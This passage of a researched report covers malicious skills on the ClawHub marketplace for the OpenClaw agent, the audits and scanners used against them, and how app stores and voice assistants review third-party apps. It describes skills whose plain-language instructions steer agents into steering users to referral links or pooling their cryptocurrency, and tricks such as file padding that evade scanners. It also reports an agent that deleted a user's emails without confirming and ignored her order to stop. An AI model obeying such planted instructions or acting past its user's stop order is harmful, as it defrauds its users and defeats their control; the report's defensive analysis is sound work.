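In early 2026, ClawHub, a marketplace for skills that extend the AI agent OpenClaw, published uploads without the kind of review OpenAI ran for its GPT Store. Security researchers soon found hundreds of skills there that delivered malware or stole passwords. ClawHub added automated scans within days of the first full audit, but some malicious skills still got through, including two that caused harm through plain-language instructions to the agent.

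### Who could publish a skill

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. People connect it to their email, calendars and messaging accounts and let it run commands on their computers. A skill teaches it a particular task through a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent loads the instructions when they seem useful for the user's request.

A ChatGPT plugin's code usually runs on the integrator's server, but a skill acts through the agent on the user's machine. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools, pointed out that a skill therefore has all the agent's permissions. It can run commands, change files, read stored credentials and send messages in the user's name.

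OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a documentation page from 2 February, describes the marketplace as "open by default". Integrators, which ClawHub calls publishers, needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, a requirement OpenClaw hoped would slow abuse without keeping out legitimate contributors. OpenClaw asked them for the skill's files and some descriptive information, and the page had no list of forbidden content. Users could download and inspect a skill's files before installing it.

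ClawHub soon grew too large for moderators to read every skill by hand. It had 2,857 skills at the start of February. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 on 22 June, including 26,229 created in March.

### What the audits counted

The security company Koi did the first full audit of ClawHub. Its report (Koi, 2026) is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent named Alex, which worked with the researcher Oren Yomtov to check all 2,857 skills. They found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov validated each finding. Koi did not explain how it screened the skills before he validated the findings, so it is hard to say how many malicious ones it may have missed.

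Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools or software updaters. Their professional-looking documentation told users to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two of the other six skills worked as advertised but had one harmful line hidden in hundreds of lines of ordinary code. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

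Snyk published its audit on 5 February. It ran its own scanner, which combines fixed rules with several AI models, on 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. The scanner looked for eight kinds of problem, and Snyk's staff reviewed hundreds of skills by hand. They confirmed that 76 skills (1.9% of the total) were malicious, and eight of these were still available on ClawHub.

Snyk's larger figures come from its scanner, which found at least one critical issue, such as a suspicious download or hidden instructions, in 534 skills (13.4%) and at least one flaw of any severity in 1,467 (36.8%). The milder flaws include fetching content from the web, which Snyk acknowledged is often a skill's entire purpose, but the headline of its post called all 1,467 "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number its staff had confirmed. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner,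 Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), Snyk's research write-up of the same audit, reported 76.

Some of the other 458 skills with critical issues may also have been malicious. Snyk reported that its critical checks raised no false alarms on 100 top skills from skills.sh, but popular, well-maintained skills are an easy test. It also reported that these checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. That figure is probably too high, because Snyk seems to have found those skills with the same scanner. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a later benchmark, a Snyk scanner caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills, although 93.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

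*ClawdPwned*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of ten security risks in applications built on language models. It identified 49 (1.9%) as "likely malicious". That label covered more than malware. One skill manipulated online votes with multiple accounts, and another, called "buy-anything", collected users' full credit card details and made purchases on its own. The publisher of "buy-anything" might say that the skill did what its name promised.

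In *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA released ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. By then an AI model was judging each skill, and it had labeled 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious.

| Audit | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
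| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984, from two registries | 76 confirmed malicious (1.9%); 1,467 with any flaw (36.8%) |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious (about 7.7%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early in the year | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious (1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 judged malicious (0.3%); 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |

### Why the counts differ

The two figures near 37% measure different things. Snyk counted technical flaws, while ClawHub's "suspicious" label meant that users should review a skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues cite a remote-control skill for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub marked it suspicious because it could also accept commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

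Counts of malicious skills also depend on how much proof researchers require. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious based on their behavior. This is probably an underestimate, because researchers who require observed harm will miss skills that misbehave only in certain conditions.

Timing explains part of the gap between Koi's and Snyk's results. Koi gave ClawHub its full list of skills for removal a few days before Snyk published, and ClawHub may have removed many of them before Snyk collected its data. ClawHub's figures for May cover only skills that were still public, not those it had already deleted.

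Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in February, but their share of the marketplace fell because ClawHub was growing even faster. *SKILLLITE* repeats a figure from the technology company Cisco that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage would fit a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi found 824 malicious skills in a registry of more than 10,700.

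Publishers who upload the same thing many times distort the counts most. Koi sorted its 341 skills into four groups by technique, and one group accounted for 98% of them. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 569 of them (81%). By comparison, publishers in the ClawHub sample studied in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) averaged 1.7 listings each. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted the skill again if someone republished it under a new name or account.

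A count of listings is still useful, since each copy is another chance for a user to install malware, but it is a poor measure of the number of attackers. ClawHub could probably have prevented much of the problem by limiting how many skills a new account could publish. One account published hundreds despite the one-week waiting period.

None of these audits measured the risk to a typical user. Snyk wrote that anyone who had installed a skill in the past month faced a 13% chance that it had a critical flaw, an estimate that assumes people choose skills at random. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. If popular skills are safer, as Snyk's test on skills.sh suggests, the average installation was less risky than the average skill listed on ClawHub.

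Most of the auditors also had products to sell. Koi used its post to introduce a free scanner for OpenClaw skills and promote its commercial product, and Snyk promoted several of its own tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a third commercial audit. Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own. NVIDIA makes one of the scanners that Koc and colleagues compared.

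This is a good reason to distrust Snyk's headline, but not the core finding. Koi published the name of every malicious skill it found, with technical details that other researchers could check. According to Unit 42 (2026), the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were distributing the same password-stealing malware.

### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub's first response was a user reporting system, which OpenClaw's creator introduced on 2–3 February, just after Koi's audit, according to the security vendor Secure Blink (2026). If more than three people reported a skill, ClawHub hid it automatically, and moderators could then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher. Reporting works best for harm that users notice, and password-stealing malware is designed to go unnoticed.

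On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines, would scan every skill. The process has several steps:

1. ClawHub packages the skill's files and computes a fingerprint, a code that identifies that exact package.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database, and uploads the package if VirusTotal has not analyzed it before.
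3. A language model at VirusTotal reads the instructions and any scripts, looking for dangerous behavior.
4. ClawHub approves skills that the model considers benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

Within about a week of Koi's audit, ClawHub went from no review to checking skills when they were listed and rechecking them afterward. The change in its written rules came later and probably mattered much less, because password-stealing malware was already obviously unwelcome and the people uploading it would have ignored a rule against it. How soon someone checked the skills mattered more. Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads to 27–29 January, so they had been available for several days when Koi checked the whole marketplace, an audit ClawHub had not required.

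By 13 April, ClawHub also had its own AI reviewer, ClawScan, which compares a skill's declared requirements with what its instructions would have the agent do. That day, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for one skill rated it "suspicious" because the skill was described as publishing and promoting content on sites such as Twitter but listed no credentials for doing so. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills as well. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for instructions and permissions that would give an agent too much power.

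ClawHub's rules were much more detailed by June. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids installation commands that hide what they run, which was the method behind ClawHavoc. It also bans tools that spend money "without clear human approval" and welcomes automation with a preview or confirmation step for risky actions. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 rule that plugins must ask first. ClawHub's audits check whether a skill discloses its powers and whether those powers suit its purpose, but OpenClaw describes no test of whether a skill actually asks before it acts.

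OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users to report security flaws in a skill's code to its publisher, not to ClawHub. The official MCP registry likewise leaves vulnerable servers listed. ClawHub does review disputes over who owns a name. These became more pressing in June, when *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) drew attention to listings under official-looking names.

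As of July 2026, each skill on ClawHub has one of six labels. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, "Pass" means ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means users should read the findings before installing the skill, "Warn" means there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. "Pending" and "Error" mean ClawHub has no result yet. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when used as intended, so a legitimate tool that posts to a user's website might be marked "Review" with medium risk.

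Separating what a skill can do from whether it does anything wrong is a sensible improvement. At the end of May, ClawHub had judged more than a third of its skills suspicious, and users who see that many warnings may start to ignore them. OpenClaw also tells users plainly that a "Pass" is not a guarantee.

### Why malicious skills passed the scans

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan did most of the screening, and described five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. The skills got through the screening in several different ways, but Unit 42 did not say how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked, so these examples can't show how often the screening failed.

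One of the five skills was presented as giving advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to always use the list's referral links. The publisher could earn commissions, while users thought they were getting neutral advice. Another skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a new token. The publisher bought the token first, at the lowest price, and could later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

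An antivirus engine mainly detects files and web addresses already known to be harmful. Neither scheme needed a harmful file, because the agent did the work with its ordinary abilities. "Always use this link" is a normal instruction in an honest shopping skill, but here it was harmful because the publisher profited without telling the user. OpenClaw had warned when it announced the VirusTotal scans that a skill using natural language to direct an agent toward harm "won't trigger a virus signature".

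Antivirus methods are only part of the explanation, though, because VirusTotal's language model and ClawScan both analyze a skill's instructions. They can interpret the wording correctly and still misclassify the skill's purpose. The advice skill was also hard to check because its product list was on the publisher's server. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without altering anything that ClawHub scanned, much as integrators can change the code behind a ChatGPT plugin.

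The other three skills delivered conventional malware, and ClawHub had less excuse for missing them. Two, uploaded on 17 May, sent the agent to an outside page for harmful installation instructions. More than 300 ClawHavoc skills had done the same, yet until mid-May ClawHub gave one of the two a "Pass" and the other no verdict. The publisher of the third had added 22 megabytes of meaningless text to a file, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly described that skill in March, but it was still available for download in mid-May.

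Larger studies confirm that the scanners flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a third scanner that searches for risky patterns in text and code. At least one of them flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 of these. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the skills ClawHub judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

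These figures show how much the scanners disagree but not which of them is right. ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that has seen the scanners' results, so a scanner's agreement with that verdict is weak evidence that the scanner is accurate. Koc and colleagues acknowledged this and called for human reviewers to settle the disputed cases.

In a small study by Xiong and Zhang of Monash University in Australia, two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 needed human review. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that a scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal caught 25%, and the pattern scanner caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that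 no scanner had flagged.

The reviewers flagged any definite concern, including one about privacy or money, so that last figure does not mean that a quarter of the apparently clean skills were malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, so it may not represent the whole marketplace. Even so, the figure is the best available evidence that a person can find many problems in skills that all three scanners rated clean.

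Outside checks of this kind have become harder. During Xiong and Zhang's study, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments. Researchers can still download individual skills, but they can no longer use the archive to see what a skill contained before its publisher changed it.

Other registries have similar problems. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied AI skills and only later added code to steal credentials. Daily scans like ClawHub's could catch this change if the new code is in the skill's own files. Another campaign began in July and used fake copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that one copy was still listed on skills.sh after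 passing three security scans.

Koc and colleagues think the most accurate test would be to run each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what the agent does, but they warn that this would be expensive for a whole registry. OpenClaw could instead limit the damage on each user's computer, even if a scanner misses the threat. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, OpenClaw 2.0 has a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default.

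## What can app store review and mandatory outside audits enforce?

App store reviewers can reject an app if they see it break a rule, and a phone's operating system can withhold data that the user hasn't agreed to share. Neither has much control over code on the developer's own server, as researchers showed with Amazon's and Google's voice assistants in 2020. An outside auditor can examine that server, but developers have a strong reason to agree to an audit only if the platform withholds something they need until they do, as Google does with apps that read people's email.

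### How Apple and Google review mobile apps

Apple checks every new app and update before it reaches the App Store. Software searches submissions for malicious patterns, compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates, so human reviewers can focus on doubtful cases. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions in 2025 for hidden or undocumented features and over 443,000 for privacy violations.

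Much of Apple's app review is quality control. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, reviewers handled 9,100,620 submissions that year and rejected 2,093,244 (23%). Developers often submit the same app more than once, so the number of rejected apps is smaller. Apple most often rejected submissions under the "performance" section of its guidelines, which covers crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. It cited that section in about 1.35 million rejections and the safety section in about 151,000.

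Apple also removed 166,899 apps that it had approved. It cited fraud for 90,608 of them and removed another 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps. Developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says this number is low because most appeals concerned apps removed for fraud or illegality.

Nearly 59,000 of the year's removals were for what Apple calls bait-and-switch. Developers got a puzzle or calculator app approved, then changed it to defraud people. Apple evidently rechecks apps after approval, but it doesn't say how long these had been available or how many people lost money.

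Google also combines automated and human review. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play and keeps checking apps afterward. In 2025 it blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

The number of apps Google Play blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million. Google says its defenses now deter people from trying to submit bad apps, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. That may be right, but Google also expanded the checks that warn developers about common faults before they submit, so some developers may have fixed apps that Google would otherwise have blocked. Google may also have missed more bad apps, since the count includes only those it caught. Deceptive apps still get past Apple's review from time to time, as MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update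 on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) noted.

### Rules a phone can enforce without a reviewer

An app must request the user's location or contacts from the operating system, which Apple or Google controls and which asks the user for permission. Without that permission, the operating system withholds the data, regardless of what the developer promised or a reviewer overlooked. This is runtime enforcement, like ChatGPT holding a deletion until the user approves it.

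Google has extended this approach to app installation. When someone tries to install an app from a web browser or messaging app, and the app requests permissions that criminals often abuse for financial fraud, Android can automatically block the installation. Google counted 266 million blocked attempts in 2025. Android also stops people from switching off its malware scanner during a phone call, because scammers talk victims into switching it off.

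These controls work because software can recognize the forbidden event. Many rules depend on purpose or honesty, which software on the phone can't observe.

| Rule | What the phone can enforce | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Don't read contacts without consent | Withhold them until the user agrees | Whether the app needs contacts at all |
| Don't let children buy things without approval | Hold the purchase until a parent approves | Whether the app describes the purchase honestly |
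| Don't include hidden features | Very little, unless a feature needs a new permission | Whether the app does anything undisclosed |
| Don't misuse personal data | Very little once the data has left the phone | Whether the developer's stated use is believable |

Google does judge whether an app's purpose justifies its access to data. It kept over 255,000 apps from getting "excessive access" to sensitive data in 2025, down from 1.3 million the year before. heise online, a German technology site, interpreted the drop as a sign that developers were following privacy policies more closely. Once Google decides an app doesn't need a user's contacts, it can enforce that decision by denying the permission.

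### Rule-breaking voice apps at Amazon and Google

Voice assistants are a closer precedent for AI tools than phone apps are. Amazon let outside developers build voice apps for Alexa, which it called "skills" (unrelated to the agent skills on ClawHub). Google called its equivalent "actions". When a user spoke to an Alexa skill, Amazon converted the speech into a structured request, sent it to the developer's server and read the reply aloud. Both companies required every voice app to pass a review, called certification, before it appeared in the store.

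*Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested certification by submitting 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions from April 2019 to July 2020. Each of these voice apps deliberately violated one of 55 policies. Some delivered advertisements or hate speech, and others asked children for their names. Most were very simple, and many broke the rule in their first response, where a reviewer could hardly miss it.

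| Voice apps | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The 100% for Alexa includes skills that Amazon rejected at first. It certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on the first attempt and rejected 41, mostly over privacy policies. The researchers then added a counter to the rejected skills so that the forbidden response came only after, say, the fifth session. Amazon approved 38 of these on the second attempt and the other three later. Because a persistent developer could reach 100% this way, the first-attempt rate of 82% is the better estimate of how often a careless developer would have passed certification. The same change did not get the remaining 233 Google actions certified.

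Amazon's reviewers usually tried no more than two or three voice responses and relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own skills. One children's skill collected full names, although its developer had stated on the form that it collected no personal information. The researchers' database recorded full names entered by whoever tested the skill, but Amazon certified it anyway. Another skill, "Surprising Art facts", contained hate speech. Amazon rejected it twice, for two different reasons, and then approved it with the same content.

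Google did better, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. For ethical reasons, the researchers preceded the most harmful responses with a spoken warning that the app contained policy-violating content for testing. Google rejected some actions because they appeared to be unfinished tests, so the warning may have prompted those rejections. Amazon's reviewers ignored the same warning, even when it also appeared in a skill's description.

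The researchers removed the forbidden content once a skill passed and reported their findings to both companies. Amazon replied that it had added more certification checks. Google said it would keep improving its processes, removed a problematic action the researchers had found in its store, and paid them a bug bounty.

Although certification was weak, researchers found violations in only a minority of published voice apps. Cheng and colleagues tested 755 children's skills already in Amazon's store and found violations in 31 (4%). Two years later, in *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues tested far more voice apps through automated conversations and found at least one violation in 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa skills (11%) and 175 of 5,583 Google actions (3%).

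### Skills that changed after approval

Certification had a larger weakness that more careful reviewers could not have fixed. Alexa developers had to declare in advance the kinds of request a skill could handle, called intents, and had to get the skill certified again to change them. But the code that decided what the skill said was on the developer's server, and the developer could rewrite it at any time without telling Amazon.

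*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) showed that developers can change what a skill does after Amazon approves it. The researchers built a trip planner with an intent for receiving a phone number, but the skill never asked for one. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code on their own server so that the skill offered to text users their itinerary and asked for their number. This did not alter anything Amazon had approved, because the intent was already in the approved version.

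The researchers also found a way around Alexa's permission system. A skill needed the user's permission to read the phone number in their account, but it could ask the user to say the number aloud without that permission. The researchers published a skill that did this, and Amazon did not flag it.

Amazon's identity checks were weak too. The researchers published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, although Amazon caught an attempt to use Philips. They also collected listings for 90,194 different skills from seven countries' stores. Among skills that requested permission to read personal data, 23.3% had privacy policies that didn't fully disclose that data. Amazon told the researchers it was investigating their findings.

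*Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (Le, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that Amazon had improved its review and was also testing skills after publication. The researchers published three harmless skills and then changed them to ask for personal information without a good reason. Amazon removed all three after about seven days. It also caught skills that waited for five or ten interactions before misbehaving, because its testers repeated common requests about ten times. Skills that used this kind of delay had passed certification in the 2020 study.

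But developers could see a pattern in the tests from their server logs. The tests seemed to last about seven weeks and to take place mostly from Monday to Wednesday. After the tests had stopped, the researchers had one skill ask for phone numbers only between 2 and 4 p.m. It stayed in the store for several months, until the researchers removed it. Another skill asked for a number only after the user gave four particular replies in order, and Amazon missed that as well.

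*Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,407 popular Alexa skills and reported that changes to a skill's outside resources still did not trigger a new certification. About 34% of the skills used content that could change without resubmission. News and weather skills need such content to work, so the figure does not measure how many skills turned harmful. The researchers judged 7% of conversations problematic, a category that included inappropriate content and privacy violations.

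Most ChatGPT plugins and Claude connectors share this weakness, because their tools also run on the integrator's server. An integrator could include an optional phone number input in a tool and start using it a month after review, much as an Alexa developer could include an intent that never fires during certification. OpenAI's daily rescans would catch a changed tool definition, but Amazon's later tests went further in one respect by running the skill and examining its replies.

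A changed reply can also do more damage in an AI assistant than in Alexa. Alexa only read the skill's words aloud, so the skill still had to fool the user into answering. In ChatGPT, injected text in a tool's result could lead the model to call another tool before the user reads anything. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) called skill certification "a seemingly intractable problem" because of how Alexa and Google Assistant were built. It warned that developers of other assistants were looking to these products for norms and conventions.

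### Google Play's self-declared privacy labels

Since 2022, Google has required developers to fill in a Data Safety form stating what data their apps collect and share. Google Play displays the answers as a label on each app's page. Like a tool annotation, the label comes from the developer, and Google does not systematically verify it.

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) tested these labels against the apps' privacy policies, which the developers also wrote. The researchers collected about 10,000 entries from Google Play in August and September 2025. Removing duplicates left 9,162 apps, of which 6,051 had a usable privacy policy. The researchers used a language model to record which of Google's 14 categories of data, such as location or contacts, each developer disclosed collecting or sharing in the policy, then compared the result with the label.

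The two documents differed in 33% of the comparisons about collection and 31% of those about sharing. These rates overstate how well the documents agree, because both leave most categories blank and so often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

When the label and the policy disagreed, the label usually made the app look better. In 26% of the comparisons about sharing, the policy disclosed something the label left out, while the reverse happened in 5%. So a user who reads only the label will tend to underestimate what the developer says it shares.

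The researchers acknowledge that a mismatch doesn't prove a label is false. Lawyers often write policies broadly to cover things an app might do someday. Google also lets developers leave out data they send to "service providers", companies that process data only on the developer's behalf, but a policy may still mention these companies. When a policy mentioned sharing only in general terms, the researchers counted every type of data the app collected as shared, which probably inflates the sharing figure. They report that sharing was still less consistent than collection when they tried other approaches.

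The finding that over 90% of apps had at least one mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each app had 14 chances to show one for collection alone. If the language model misread 5% of categories at random, about half of all apps with matching documents would still appear inconsistent. Errors of roughly this size are plausible, since the model's F1 score for collection was about 92% in a check of 100 apps. But such errors could not explain disagreement in a third of all comparisons.

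Google could detect some contradictory labels without consulting a privacy policy. Among the 3,111 apps without a usable policy, 24% had labels stating that the app shared data but collected none, which the researchers consider contradictory under Google's own definitions. If they are right, Google could catch this with a simple check on the form, much as it already warns developers about broken links to privacy policies. The number of these labels that were public suggests that Google wasn't even checking whether the answers were consistent.

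### Google's mandatory audit for apps that read email

Google is much stricter about apps that read a user's Gmail or other sensitive account data. These apps must request restricted scopes, Google's term for the permissions that give the widest access. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, any app that requests them and can reach the data from or through a third-party server must pass a security assessment by a Google-approved outside assessor, and again at least every 12 months. Google exempts apps that people build for themselves or a few acquaintances, apps still in testing, and apps that an organization uses only internally.

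Before the assessment, Google itself reviews the app. The developer has to explain why narrower permissions wouldn't be enough and supply a video showing how the app uses each permission it requests. Google estimates that the whole process takes about six weeks.

The assessor tests whether the app handles data securely and can delete it when a user asks. The tests follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA). According to the App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*, it builds on an established web security checklist from the organization OWASP. Leviathan Security, an assessor, lists 14 categories of checks on its own page, *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*.

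Google's *Security Assessment* describes two levels of review, AL1 and AL2, which Google assigns based on an app's number of users, the permissions it requests and other signs of risk. According to DeepStrike, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, developers at AL1 run the tests themselves and the lab reviews their evidence, while at AL2 the lab does the testing. AL1 therefore provides more assurance than a developer's promise, but it still relies on evidence the developer produces.

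At the most thorough level, the assessor may also inspect the developer's cloud system. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which still uses the older name "Tier 3", says the assessor needs read-only access to the system that will hold Google users' data. Reviewers for app stores and AI directories rarely get such access. Developers must fix all critical and high-severity problems to pass, and each annual test covers the whole app even if nothing has changed.

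Google can enforce the requirement because it holds the data. An app that skips verification shows users a warning and can sign up only 100 users over its lifetime. If Google rejects an app, the permissions it didn't approve stop working. Google may also suspend an app if its developer leaves a critical flaw unfixed. Enforcement was less consistent at first. In January 2020, GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* described an app, Wordzen, that had skipped the assessment but still had full access to Gmail "by some miracle".

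### Who pays, and what the audit is worth

Developers negotiate the price with the assessor and pay it directly, and Google takes no fee. Nylas' *Express Google OAuth Security Review*, an advertisement for a discounted service, put earlier estimates of the price at $15,000 to $75,000. The developer of inbox.dog, a small email product, later paid about $550 for a middle tier that relied on an automated scan. The earlier prices could have kept small developers out. They can afford the cheaper audit, but it presumably finds fewer problems.

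Letting developers choose and pay their own assessor creates a conflict of interest. TAC Security, the company that assessed inbox.dog, advertises the "Fastest Turn Around Time with 100% Success Rate". The success rate may only mean that its customers fix their problems and then pass, which is how the process should work. But an assessor with a reputation for failing developers would probably lose business to one that promises success.

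Some developers find the process confusing or intrusive. In the Google forum thread *CASA security assessment for Android app*, jacekschibsted couldn't tell whether the required scanning software was free and was reluctant to send an app's entire code to a third party.

A comparison of breaches at assessed and unassessed apps would be better evidence of the audit's worth, and even the share of apps that fail at first would help. Google's pages about the assessment give neither, so the case for the audit rests mainly on what it examines. A test of sign-in and access controls would have had a fair chance of finding the PluginLab flaw of 2023, which let an attacker take over other people's plugin accounts. It would be much less likely to find a mislabeled calendar tool, because a secure server can run one. OWASP's checklist, in the version Leviathan describes, also predates ChatGPT and was not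 written to test whether a model follows instructions hidden in an email.

Google's rules also forbid developers from training general-purpose AI models on users' data. An assessor would have difficulty confirming that a developer had complied, because the developer could copy the data to a system that the assessment doesn't cover.

### Outside audits and AI directories

OpenAI and Anthropic do not list an outside security audit among their requirements for submitting a plugin or connector. ClawHub and the official MCP registry do not list one either, though security companies voluntarily carried out audits on ClawHub.

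Some AI tools have to pass an outside audit anyway, because Google's requirement makes no exception for them. If the notes service from earlier offered a tool that searched users' Gmail through its own server, it would need the audit whether people used the tool in ChatGPT, in Claude or on the service's own website. The company that holds the data imposes the requirement, so it covers only tools that request that company's data. A tool that deletes files from the integrator's own service could enter either directory without an outside audit.

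AI assistants also make it easier for data to reach software that nobody has assessed. Suppose a user connects ChatGPT to Gmail and also installs a travel plugin. The model might read a hotel booking in an email and pass the details to the plugin. Google's assessment requirement applies to apps that request access to Gmail. The travel plugin doesn't request access, so its developer presumably wouldn't need an assessment, even though the plugin receives text from the user's email.

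An agent on the user's own computer may avoid the audit. Someone who sets up a private connection between OpenClaw and their own Gmail account seems to qualify for Google's personal-use exemption. Google wrote that exemption for people who know and trust the app they are running, but any skill the user then installs from ClawHub gets the same access to their mail as the agent.

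## Should a safeguard sit with the platform or with the integrator?

A safeguard works only if the party responsible for it can both detect the problem and stop it. The platform can do both for user confirmation, because its host shows the prompt and sends the call. Checking whether a user may delete a particular note falls to the integrator. Other safeguards are harder to assign because one party can detect the problem and another can stop it.

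### The case for the platform

A platform can protect the users of every plugin with one change. In 2023 Johann Rehberger wrote to plugin developers one at a time about their vulnerable plugins. Embrace the Red reported that this approach no longer scaled because OpenAI was adding so many plugins. Rehberger wanted a fix in ChatGPT itself "so not every developer has to worry about it".

The platform also controls the confirmation screen, and users can't create a reliable one by asking the model for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. An integrator can't do much better, because its questions for the user also have to pass through the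 host.

It also seems fair for platforms to pay for some of the safety work. Each new plugin gives people another reason to use ChatGPT or Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from plugins they didn't build. But this is only a reason for platforms to pay, and a platform that pays for a check may still lack the information to carry it out.

### The odds that 51 integrators all comply

Rehberger had counted 51 plugins that used OAuth and so could probably act on a user's account. Suppose OpenAI had left confirmation entirely to their developers, and each developer had a 95% chance of getting it right. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that all 51 succeed is:

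0.95^51 ≈ 0.07

There would be a 93% chance that at least one plugin acted without asking, and on average two or three would. Even if each developer had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be only 60%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.9% from each developer.

The 95% figure is illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because developers often share code. In 2023, several plugins relied on the PluginLab framework, and one flaw in it exposed them all. If all 51 plugins had used a single framework with a 95% chance of asking correctly, the probability of full compliance would be 0.95 instead of 0.07, but there would be a 5% chance that all 51 failed together. The average number of failures would be the same either way.

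A confirmation step in ChatGPT is also shared code. If it too had only a 95% chance of working, moving the safeguard to the platform would not reduce the average number of unprotected plugins. By this calculation, the platform is the better place for the safeguard only if its check is more reliable than a typical integrator's or easier to repair. Both seem likely, since OpenAI can test one screen much more thoroughly than 51 developers can each test their own, and a single repair would reach every plugin.

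Some failures are also deliberate. An attacker who publishes a plugin does not intend to comply, and one such plugin makes full compliance across the store impossible. But few people install all 51 plugins. Under the original assumptions, someone who uses three has an 86% chance that all three ask first. The 7% chance of full compliance applies to the whole store, so it overstates the danger to most users.

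The platform and the integrator could also both check for unwanted actions. If each check misses 5% of them, and the misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. The share would be much higher if the two checks tend to miss the same actions.

### The case for the integrator

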